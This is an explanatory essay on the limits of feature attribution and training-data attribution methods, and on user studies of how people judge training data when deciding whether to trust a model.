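sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Specificity is the worst-case chance, across all possible models, of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. Tossing a coin gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

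For example, suppose two models use only monthly income, and both give an applicant who earns $4,000 an approval score of 0.6. Between $3,500 and $4,500, the score rises with income in a straight line in the first model and falls in a straight line in the second. Half the people in the baseline have incomes in this range, spread evenly around $4,000, so their average score is 0.6 in both models. If each model gives the other half an average of 0.4, the overall average is 0.5. Completeness then requires income to have an attribution of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 in both models. From that attribution, the applicant can't tell whether earning $4,300 would help or hurt. With several features, linearity allows the same construction for each one separately.

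This is a worst-case result, and the models that developers train might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, were sometimes much better on tables of data. No method clearly beat guessing on images.

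The theorem still allows several ways to find out how a model responds to a feature. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. Gradients are reliable for extremely small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the income to $4,300 and see what the model predicts. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether an X-ray model responds to 10 pixels that might contain a watermark, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. The check would detect over 90% of models that respond and raise no false alarms. Applicants usually lack the access needed to run such tests, though an auditor may have it.

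More recent work by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extends this limitation to other methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction did not. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. No finite number of explanations changes this. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, and gradients do if the reader knows a limit on how quickly they can change.

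Günther and colleagues reach a similar result for counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed case that would have received a different decision, such as the same applicant with an income of $4,500. These explanations are always informative if no case closer to the original would have changed the decision, but the programs used in practice usually can't guarantee this. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing how simple its model is. The researchers accept that uninformative explanations may still help developers find faults. Their results concern what a reader can conclude with certainty, rather than what is likely.

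Both theorems apply even if the provider of an explanation is honest. Research cited by Günther and colleagues shows that a dishonest provider can make a biased model produce attributions that look harmless.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

LIME revealed the snow in the wolf photographs, and heat maps revealed the source tags in the horse photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of one class. They counted a network as relying on the added feature if adding it to other images switched the network's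 answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

The researchers compared heat maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. The results for the hand X-rays with a tag were as follows.

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag: its map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
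| Network that ignores the tag: its map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not, so someone who saw a bright tag could easily have wrongly concluded that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised no false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

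In a second experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, shortcut | Warning, sound model | Warning, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
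| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing them. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found the source tags on the horse photographs without suspecting them beforehand, which is further evidence against a blanket conclusion. But the tag was common in their collection, and an auditor whose sample contains no images with the shortcut is much less likely to find it.

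### Equally accurate models with different explanations

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still depend on an accident of training. In loan data, the loan amount and the monthly instalment tend to rise together, so a model that relies mainly on one may be as accurate as a model that relies mainly on the other. Two lenders could then refuse the same applicant and give different reasons, each accurate for that lender's model.

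Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it puts features in the order of their importance in the model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same if the developer retrains the model with different random choices.
- It is complete, so it ranks every pair of features.

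The proof is short. If training can produce one good model that relies more on the amount and another that relies more on the instalment, a faithful ranking must order the two features differently for each model, so it isn't stable. Declaring a tie would make the ranking stable but not complete. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

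Networks for medical data have the same problem. *Signal or noise?* examines networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained accurate networks on the same data for the same task, changing only the random starting point. Attribution maps from different networks had an average correlation of just 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the recording. The maps were also too vague for a doctor to tell whether a highlighted wave mattered for its height, shape or timing.

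Instability matters most to people who use a model to learn about the world. A doctor who wants to know which part of a heartbeat indicates disease should not rely on the map from one network. For a loan applicant, a faithful explanation of the one model that made the decision is still the right explanation. But if an equally accurate model would have produced a different reason, the reason the applicant received partly reflects the lender's choice of model, and the applicant could fairly ask why the lender chose that model.

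Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores from at least 25 separately trained models. The chance that a ranking flips then falls below 1%, but interchangeable features are reported as tied. The average also describes all the models together, so if the lender uses only one of them, the applicant still needs an explanation of that one.

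## Tracing a decision to particular training examples

A feature attribution can show that membership of group B counted against a smiling person in the face model's prediction, but not which training photographs led to this. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples influenced one prediction.

The exact definition takes the form of an experiment. The analyst trains the model on all the data and records its loss on the case in question, a number that is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct answer. The analyst then takes out one training example, retrains the model and records the loss again:

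influence of *z* on *t* = *L*(*t*, trained without *z*) − *L*(*t*, trained with *z*)

A training example has a positive influence on a case if it helped the model with that case. If nobody knows the right answer yet, as with a new loan applicant, the analyst can instead compare the probabilities the model predicts with and without the example. A lender with 1.3 million loans would have to retrain its model 1.3 million times to test each one, so most methods only estimate the result.

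### Removing one photograph or hundreds

The face model is simple enough for an exact answer. Assume that the mouth stays right 85% of the time, whichever photographs the developer removes. If *h* happy and *s* sad photographs from group B remain, the chance that a smiling person from group B is happy is

0.85*h* / (0.85*h* + 0.15*s*)

| Photographs removed | Chance of "happy" |
|---|---|
| None | 38.64% |
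| 1 sad, group B | 38.69% |
| 10 sad, group B | 39.17% |
| 167 sad, group B | 50.03% |
| 400 sad, group B, and 400 happy, group A | 85% |

All 450 sad photographs from group B have the same influence, so a list of the ten most influential would be an arbitrary selection. A reader could study those ten faces and find nothing wrong with any of them, and the model would give the same answer without them. The cause is the whole set. (Removing the happy photographs from group A makes no difference to this face, but it corrects the opposite error for sad people in group A.)

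The influence of a set of examples is also not the sum of their individual influences. Removing the first sad photograph adds 0.053 percentage points, and 400 times that would bring the chance to only 60%. This estimate is too low because each removal matters more as fewer sad photographs remain. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for this, and for linear models the corrected estimates were closer to the true effect of removing a group.

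Redundant training data can hide an influence. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it has group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group changes nothing. Shapley values would give each group a quarter of the credit, so every pair would score one half, even though groups 1 and 3 are enough for the model to succeed and groups 1 and 2 are not. The paper's method therefore predicts the result for each subset directly instead of adding up scores.

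### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining with a technique from statistics. They calculated what would happen if a training example counted for very slightly less, and extrapolated from there to removing it:

influence of *z* on *t* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The number of training examples is *n*. The first gradient describes how the loss on the case responds to the weights. The last term is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the model's weights. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which accounts for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the other examples. Inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of *p*³ steps for *p* weights,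 or 10¹⁸ for a network with a million, so Koh and Liang approximated the product.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. The data included 24 children under 10, of whom 3 had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving about 20,000 patients with only 4 children among them, including the 3 who had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child. But for one misjudged child, each of the 4 children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. A short list of influential patients was enough to find the cause here because so few patients were responsible.

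### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no Hessian. It uses copies of the model's weights saved during training:

score = Σ ηᵢ × ∇*L*(*w*ᵢ, *z*) · ∇*L*(*w*ᵢ, *t*)

Here *w*ᵢ are the weights at the *i*th save and ηᵢ is the training step size at that time. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on *z* also reduces the loss on *t*. The score therefore measures how *z* contributed during training, not what would have happened without it. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when a dataset contains near-copies, because removing one copy may have no effect even if the copies matter together.

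TracIn's developers deliberately mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the training images by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same image. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. This is good evidence that TracIn helps to clean data, but weaker evidence that it explains predictions. TracIn's theory also assumes training on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow.

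Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, went back to retraining. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's confidence in the correct answer from a list of which training images it had seen:

confidence ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ × (1 if image *i* was in the training half, otherwise 0)

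The weight θᵢ is the influence of image *i*. The formulas also worked for sets that were not random. The researchers examined 300 test images and estimated that, for about half of them, removing a chosen 0.4% or less of the training data would make networks get the image wrong. Retraining confirmed that removing the chosen sets was enough to do this for over 90% of the 300.

TRAK approximates this at far lower cost. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe five steps:

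1. Approximate the trained network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients for each example.
2. Compress each gradient, which may have millions of entries, to a few thousand numbers by random projection.
3. Apply a standard influence formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
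5. Shrink the scores towards zero, so that the smallest disappear.

For training example *i*, the third step gives the score φ(*t*)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ). The φ terms are compressed gradients, Φ is the table of these gradients for all the training data, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gives to the example's correct label. The factor 1 − *p*ᵢ moves scores toward zero for examples the network already fits well.

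### Similar examples are not necessarily causes

A simpler explanation shows the training examples that most resemble the case. For the smiling face from group B, these would be other smiling people from group B. Sad, unsmiling people from that group resemble the face less, but they are the main reason the model treats the group as a sign of sadness.

Koh and Liang found a similar gap in two real classifiers that both correctly recognised a photograph of a fish. In one, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from the photograph. In the other, a neural network, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs.

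To test the difference, Park and colleagues took questions that a language model had answered correctly after training on a set of short texts, removed some of the texts and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 34% without the texts that TRAK had picked, but by only 10% without the texts most similar to the questions and 12% without those labelled as stating the relevant facts. The model may have combined facts from other texts or learned from their grammar, although errors in the labels may also have contributed.

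Similar examples can still be a faithful explanation if the model works by comparison. Rudin's bird classifier does, so its stored examples, or prototypes, show how it reached its answer. But they may not be causes in the sense of the removal experiment, since a network trained without one of them might have stored another instead.

### Accuracy and cost

Researchers usually test attribution methods by retraining a model on many random subsets of its data and checking whether the attribution scores correctly predict the ranking of the retrained models' outputs. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With 100 networks, TRAK scored about 0.36 on CIFAR-10, which was comparable to datamodels and took less than a hundredth of the computation. A score of 0.36 still leaves much of the variation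 in outputs unexplained.

Koh and Liang found that influence functions closely matched retraining for logistic regression. They also reported a correlation of 0.86 for a neural network, but the network had only 2,616 weights, and they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting from scratch. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined those experiments, including the procedures used to judge the estimates.

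One problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a single best set of weights, which is rarely true of deep networks. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the estimates instead approximate the effect of changing an example's importance while keeping the network close to its current weights and outputs. An estimate can approximate this effect well and still fail to predict what retraining would do.

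Chance is another problem, since networks trained on the same data can differ. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that this makes even the exact influence of an example vary between runs. The expected error of any prediction about retraining therefore has two parts:

mean squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

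No attribution method can reduce the second part. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead predict how the data affect the spread of possible outputs. The tests are noisy too, because both the retrained models and the scores depend on chance (*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, 2026).

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made it possible to trace the decisions of one particular model, such as the one that refused an applicant, to training examples. The method fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, which otherwise vary at random, then works backwards through every training step to calculate the influence function exactly. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the method's predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.96 with the true results, compared with 0.25 for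 earlier methods.

To explain one prediction, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. That took 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image, but explaining 10,000 loan decisions would take at least as much computation as training the model 30,000 times. The method also becomes less accurate as more data are removed, because it extrapolates from a tiny change. In the face example, even an exact influence function would predict 60% instead of 85% if the 400 sad photographs were removed. So MAGIC largely solves the problem of predicting the effects of small changes to the data, but a confound may involve a large part of a dataset.

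Outsiders rarely have the training records that MAGIC requires. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that TRAK's scores remained informative even when researchers computed them from an untrained network with random weights. This could help an auditor who has the data but not the model. It also means that plausible scores don't prove the analyst examined the model being audited.

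### What practitioners want from these explanations

Researchers began studying demand for such explanations after most of the methods existed. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten practitioners and found that the methods were little known and not in use. Developers said that data quality often mattered most for performance, and they relied mainly on their own experience to improve the data. End users were open to explanations based on training data but did not prioritize them.

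A later paper, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), describes ten such interviews in more detail and adds a survey of 31 people who had built machine learning models. Participants saw a misclassified bird and a wrong credit decision in a mock debugging tool. They could choose how many training examples to see, from one to ten, and which effect to rank them by: that of removing them, relabelling them or giving them more weight.

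In 64% of responses, people chose to see ten examples, the maximum, mainly because a group gave them a better overview of the error. Nobody chose to see only one. People chose giving examples more weight, which stood in for collecting more data like them, in 39% of responses, removing examples in 38% and relabelling them in 23%. The choice tended to depend on what they thought had caused the error. Someone who suspected too little variety in the data wanted to know what to add, which can't be read directly from ranking examples by the effect of removing them.

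The participants were practitioners, some of them the researchers' own contacts, so the results are a guide to what developers want rather than what people refused a loan by a model want. Some newer methods better fit the preference for groups of examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a whole subset of training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without it, which favours varied examples over near-copies.

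### Following the trace back to raw records

An influential training example may have been shaped by earlier choices about how to prepare the data. *From XAI to XEE* (Missier, Torlone and colleagues, 2025) combines TracIn with a tool that records every change to the data before training. The researchers trained a small network to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, then used TracIn to rank passengers by their influence on its prediction for a 14-year-old girl. A girl named Lillian Asplund ranked first. They suggest that the influential passengers may resemble the 14-year-old in age or sex, but Asplund's age was missing from the raw data, and the preparation script had filled in the passengers' median age.

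For the face model, the same kind of trace would lead from the sad photographs of group B back to news coverage of disasters and show how the confound arose, provided the attribution was right. Missier and colleagues did not check whether the passengers TracIn identified had influenced the prediction, and they leave tests with users to future work.

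## What people conclude when shown training data

Few users could trace a decision to individual training examples, even if a maker let them. Makers can more easily describe the dataset or show part of it, but the argument for disclosure depends on people drawing sound conclusions from what they see. Many people already know that training data matter. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), a survey of 100 students, 74% named training data as a source of bias in AI, compared with 58% for algorithms and 56% for insufficient human oversight. But people can know that training data cause bias and still fail to recognise a biased dataset.

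### A written description of the data

In *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021), Anik and Bunt turned the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues had designed mainly for developers, into a web page for ordinary users. Users could open answers to specific questions under five headings: how the makers collected the data, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, potential issues and general information. Anik and Bunt first discussed an early version with 17 people, 9 of whom had not known that machine learning systems could be unfair. They then dropped the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset because participants did not find them useful, though an auditor might have wanted those answers.

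In the main study, 27 people each read about four imaginary systems and the data behind them. Nine had some training or experience in machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering only, and ten had neither. Two of the descriptions, for a system that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions, contained red flags such as unbalanced demographics, small samples and known problems. The data for the other two, a university admissions system and one that identifies speakers by voice, looked fairly balanced. The table gives participants' median ratings.

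| Rating | Scale | Balanced data | Red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| How well the description conveyed the data | 1–7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Participants trusted a system less when its description gave them reason to, as they should if their trust is calibrated. But their trust fell only modestly, and even when the description contained red flags, the median trust rating stayed above the scale's midpoint of 24.

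The data may not account for the whole difference, because the red flags always came with the bail and facial expression systems. People may trust an algorithm that recommends bail less than one that recognises voices, whatever its training data. Anik and Bunt could have separated the effect of the data from that of the system by giving half the participants a bail system with balanced data. They also included a description of the data in every condition, because they preferred to cover more kinds of system. The study therefore compares favourable descriptions with unfavourable ones and can't show whether disclosure itself raises or lowers trust.

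In interviews, all 27 participants said the descriptions had affected their trust. For 22, the effect depended on what the descriptions said. One remarked that "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". The other five trusted the systems more just because somebody had provided a description. Jacovi and colleagues would call this trust unwarranted, since a bad system with a description would have gained it too. With so few participants, the true share of people who react this way could be from under 10% to over a third.

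Two thirds of the participants (18) found the demographics the most influential part, and 12 said that these had given them a clear picture of possible biases. One participant with machine learning experience saw that most applicants in the admissions data were from Canada and concluded that the model would favour Canadians. This doesn't follow, because if the university had rejected most of its Canadian applicants, a model could learn to rate Canadians lower. The shortage of other applicants is better evidence that the model might be less accurate for them than that it would favour Canadians. The systems were imaginary, so Anik and Bunt had no models to check such predictions against.

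Ratings did not differ significantly between people with and without machine learning experience. Four of the nine experienced participants suspected that the descriptions would suit people like themselves better. Almost all the others said the descriptions were easy to follow, though nobody tested their understanding. Three experienced participants said they could not judge a system's fairness without also knowing which factors went into its decisions.

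### A sample of labelled photographs

Anik and Bunt's participants spent an average of 31 minutes on the four descriptions and the questionnaires. Most users would not spend that long, so a maker might show them a few training examples instead. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested this on 430 people online, about 80% of them white. They introduced "training data credibility", meaning how trustworthy users consider the training data. They measured it by averaging four ratings, from 1 to 7, of how strongly people agreed that the data were credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable. Because this measures a belief, the score can be high even if the data are poor.

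The participants visited the website of "Emotion Reader AI", which supposedly recognised facial expressions. The site told them that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 photographs to train it, though in fact there was no AI. The experiment had five steps:

1. Participants watched a video of a crowd worker labelling faces, saw a labelling tool that they could not use, or labelled three faces themselves.
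2. They looked at a small set of happy and sad faces with labels. For about half the participants every label was right, and for the rest half the labels were wrong.
3. They rated the credibility of the training data.
4. Two thirds of them saw the system's answers for two Black and two white faces. In the unbiased version all four answers were right. In the biased version the answers were right for both white faces and wrong for both Black ones. The remaining third saw no answers.
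5. They rated three kinds of trust: cognitive (belief that the system is competent and reliable), affective (an emotional bond with it) and behavioural (willingness to act on its judgements).

Accurate labels raised the credibility rating by 3.15 points. It made no significant difference who had done the labelling. To estimate how far the higher credibility carried over into trust, Chen and Sundar used a mediation analysis:

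indirect effect = (effect of accurate labels on credibility) × (change in trust per point of credibility)

Among participants who had watched the crowd worker, the effect was about 2 points on a seven-point scale for behavioural trust (3.15 × 0.63), about 1.5 for affective trust (3.15 × 0.46) and about 0.7 for cognitive trust (3.15 × 0.21). The pattern was the same in the other groups. The effect also depended on what people saw the system do.

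| Effect of accurate labels, through credibility, on | No answers shown | Unbiased answers | Biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 1.35 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Affective trust | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Behavioural trust | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.39 |

Once people had seen biased answers, accurate labels no longer increased their cognitive trust, which stayed at about 3.6 out of 7 however credible they had found the data. But the labels still increased their affective trust and willingness to act on the system's judgements. Chen and Sundar warn that people may rely too much on a system that has just shown racial bias.

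The danger may be smaller than this suggests. Average ratings across the whole experiment were 2.59 for affective trust and 3.06 for behavioural trust, both below the midpoint of 4. People can also reasonably prefer accurate labels even in a biased system. If half of the happy faces are labelled "sad" and half of the sad faces are labelled "happy", the labels contain no information about emotion, and a model could not learn from them to recognise emotion in anyone's face.

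Wording may also explain part of the contrast between the three kinds of trust. Chen and Sundar started with 12 statements about cognitive trust but kept only five, all of them negative, so this measure may reflect suspicion more than confidence. They also assigned the labels at random but could not randomize how credible participants found the data. Someone who is generally trusting might rate both the data and the system highly, which would inflate the estimated link between the two.

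Accurate labels also don't rule out a confound like the one in the 1,000 faces. Chen and Sundar advise designers to promote the credibility of a system's labelled data rather than only its accuracy. Following this advice for the face model would raise users' trust without alerting them to the shortcut. The experiment compared perfect labels with useless ones, and the researchers leave open whether people would respond to the smaller differences in real datasets.

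### Signs of diversity

A maker could also tell users that its data come from a diverse group of people. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (Chen and Sundar, 2024) tested the effect of such statements on 597 people. According to an earlier abstract by Chen, the study independently varied four things: whether participants saw signs of racial diversity in the training data, whether they saw such signs in the labellers' backgrounds, whether the system's answers were racially biased, and whether the system asked for feedback. Each of the 16 combinations had about 37 people.

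Signs of diversity in either the training data or the labellers led people to apply the representativeness heuristic, a rule of thumb that associates diversity with fair outcomes. People who applied it tended to expect the system to be fairer and to trust it more. Chen and Sundar (2023) add that people who expected the system to be fair could trust it more even after seeing biased answers.

This inference is reasonable when the main risk is that a group is missing or rare in the data. But the developer of the face model could truthfully advertise that the training data has equal numbers from both groups, and users would then expect fair treatment from a model that relies on a shortcut.

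According to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, people were less willing to adopt an unbiased system if it asked for feedback, which the researchers had not expected. White users in particular took the request as a sign that the system was less useful, although it carried no information about the system's quality. When the system's answers were biased, the option to give feedback did not significantly change people's behavioural trust.

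### Photographs in which race predicts emotion

Chen and Sundar also tested whether people can spot racial imbalance for themselves, in a study presented as a poster in 2021. Their 2023 paper summarises it in one sentence, without a sample size or figures. Some people saw labelled training data, either racially balanced or imbalanced, and others saw the features behind the system's classifications. People could not tell the balanced data from the imbalanced data and considered both equally biased, apparently more biased than the version that showed features. If so, showing the data made even a balanced dataset look suspect, which would discourage honest makers from disclosing it.

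A larger study followed. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, ran three online experiments with 769 people in total, again with a mock system that recognised facial expressions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the photographs. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, the researchers left out some racial groups, so that participants might see only white people in both categories. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and five versions of the data:

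| Happy faces | Sad faces | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| White | Black | Race predicts emotion |
| Black | White | Race predicts emotion |
| White | White | Black people are missing |
| Black | Black | White people are missing |
| No link with race | No link with race | None |

In all three experiments, the researchers asked people whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most reported no bias. People mostly began to notice bias when they saw the system misclassify Black people's expressions while doing well on white people's. Sundar said the study's most important discovery was that people failed to notice that race and emotion went together.

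It is not entirely clear why people failed the question. To answer correctly from the photographs, a participant had to see the pattern and realise that a model would learn from it. Someone who noticed that all the sad faces were Black might have assumed that the system looks only at mouths and eyes. Explaining how training works might help this person, while someone who had not noticed the pattern would need to have it pointed out.

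A system's answers are more direct evidence of its behaviour than its training data, so it is sensible to judge the system by them. But in these experiments the researchers chose which answers to show. Suppose a user saw the face model's answers for four random photographs from the original collection. The model is right on 90% of the photographs in that collection, so the user would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of seeing no mistakes. A maker who wanted to hide the shortcut could easily pick four correct answers. If users overlook the confound in the data and see only correct answers, they have no reason to doubt the model.

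### People who notice more

In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the racial bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Two participants in the study by Anik and Bunt also looked for people like themselves. One reasoned that a rejected applicant from India who found that only 1% of the admissions data came from Indians would suspect that the model had not learned to assess them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a research project at the University of Miami, is based on the similar idea that users may feel excluded and begin to suspect the data when a system's explanations use examples that look nothing like them.

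This is an argument for showing training data to the people a system will affect, as well as to its buyers, who may belong to groups that the data portray well. But it isn't a reliable safeguard, because most of the Black participants' advantage disappeared when the data portrayed someone else negatively, and people may be unable to notice a confound involving a hospital's scanner or a photograph's source tag.

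### Why a chart can succeed where photographs fail

Anik and Bunt's participants responded to problems in the data, while most of Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants overlooked them. A confound may be harder to see than a missing group, but that can't fully explain the difference, because people also failed to report bias when every face in the training data was white.

The form of the information probably matters more. Suppose the developer of the face model shows users 10 happy faces and 10 sad ones, chosen at random. About 9 of the happy faces will come from group A and about 9 of the sad ones from group B. If group and emotion were unrelated, fewer than one in 8,000 such samples would be that lopsided in that direction. Twenty photographs are therefore enough evidence of a link for anyone who counts the faces from each group in each category and compares the counts. People who are looking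 at expressions have no reason to do this, but a chart would show them the counts directly.

The chart has to show the relevant imbalance, however. Anik and Bunt's participants saw bar charts of each dataset's demographics, which made it obvious if most of the people were white or male. For the 1,000 faces, users would need a chart of emotion by group, and none of these studies tested whether ordinary users would understand one. Anik and Bunt later studied how to present information about training data, in 2024 and 2026.

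Other differences between the two studies could also explain the results. Anik and Bunt asked people to go through each description, which sometimes listed known problems, and then interviewed them for 40 to 60 minutes. Each of their participants also saw both good and bad datasets, while Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants each saw only one version of the data. Seeing a mixed set of faces as well might have made an all-white set look more suspicious.

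People who have a reason to study training examples may learn more from them, and a designer responsible for an app has more reason to look for faults than an online participant. In *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications* (2023), professional app designers could browse all 300 images used to train a model. One said that seeing the images made it possible to anticipate the model's mistakes. That set was small enough to skim, but most real datasets are far larger.

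### Reasoning from the amount of data

No one appears to have repeated these experiments directly. The closest 2026 study, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* by Tong, Jung and colleagues, gave people explicit figures instead of photographs. Its 85 participants, most of them familiar with machine learning, answered 28 questions about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of two races, A and B. Each question gave a different combination of two facts: how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone, and how much training data there was for each race. The amounts were equal, unspecified, or 3 or 20 times larger for race A.

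In one question, for example, the model trained only on race A was 88% accurate, the model trained only on race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

- one that was 88% accurate for both races;
- one that was 83% accurate for both races;
- one that was 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B.

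When the separate models differed in accuracy, people gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference, even though the first system would have been better for race B and no worse for race A. But when race A had more data and higher accuracy, as in the example, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When race A had more data but lower accuracy, people rated the unequal system significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues conclude that participants saw a gap in accuracy as more legitimate when a shortage of data could not explain it.

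People used the amount of data to judge whether a difference came from poor data collection or from a task that was harder for one group, which is more sophisticated reasoning than anything in the experiments with photographs. But they knew that more data usually helps a model, and the questions put the relevant figures side by side. The researchers kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, excluding those who did not finish, answered too quickly or gave inconsistent answers. The main comparison is between a significant result in one situation and a non-significant result in another, which does not prove that the two situations differ, and the study does not report a direct test of that difference. It also measured judgements of fairness, which may not match how far people would trust such a system with their own diagnosis.

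### From ratings to decisions

The studies by Anik and Bunt and by Chen and Sundar record only what people said about mock systems, in situations where a wrong judgement had no consequences for them. Even the measure of "behavioural trust" consisted of three questionnaire statements about what people would be willing to do. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) did ask people to make decisions. They found that accurate but irrelevant information, including similar cases from the training data, made people follow a discriminatory model more often.

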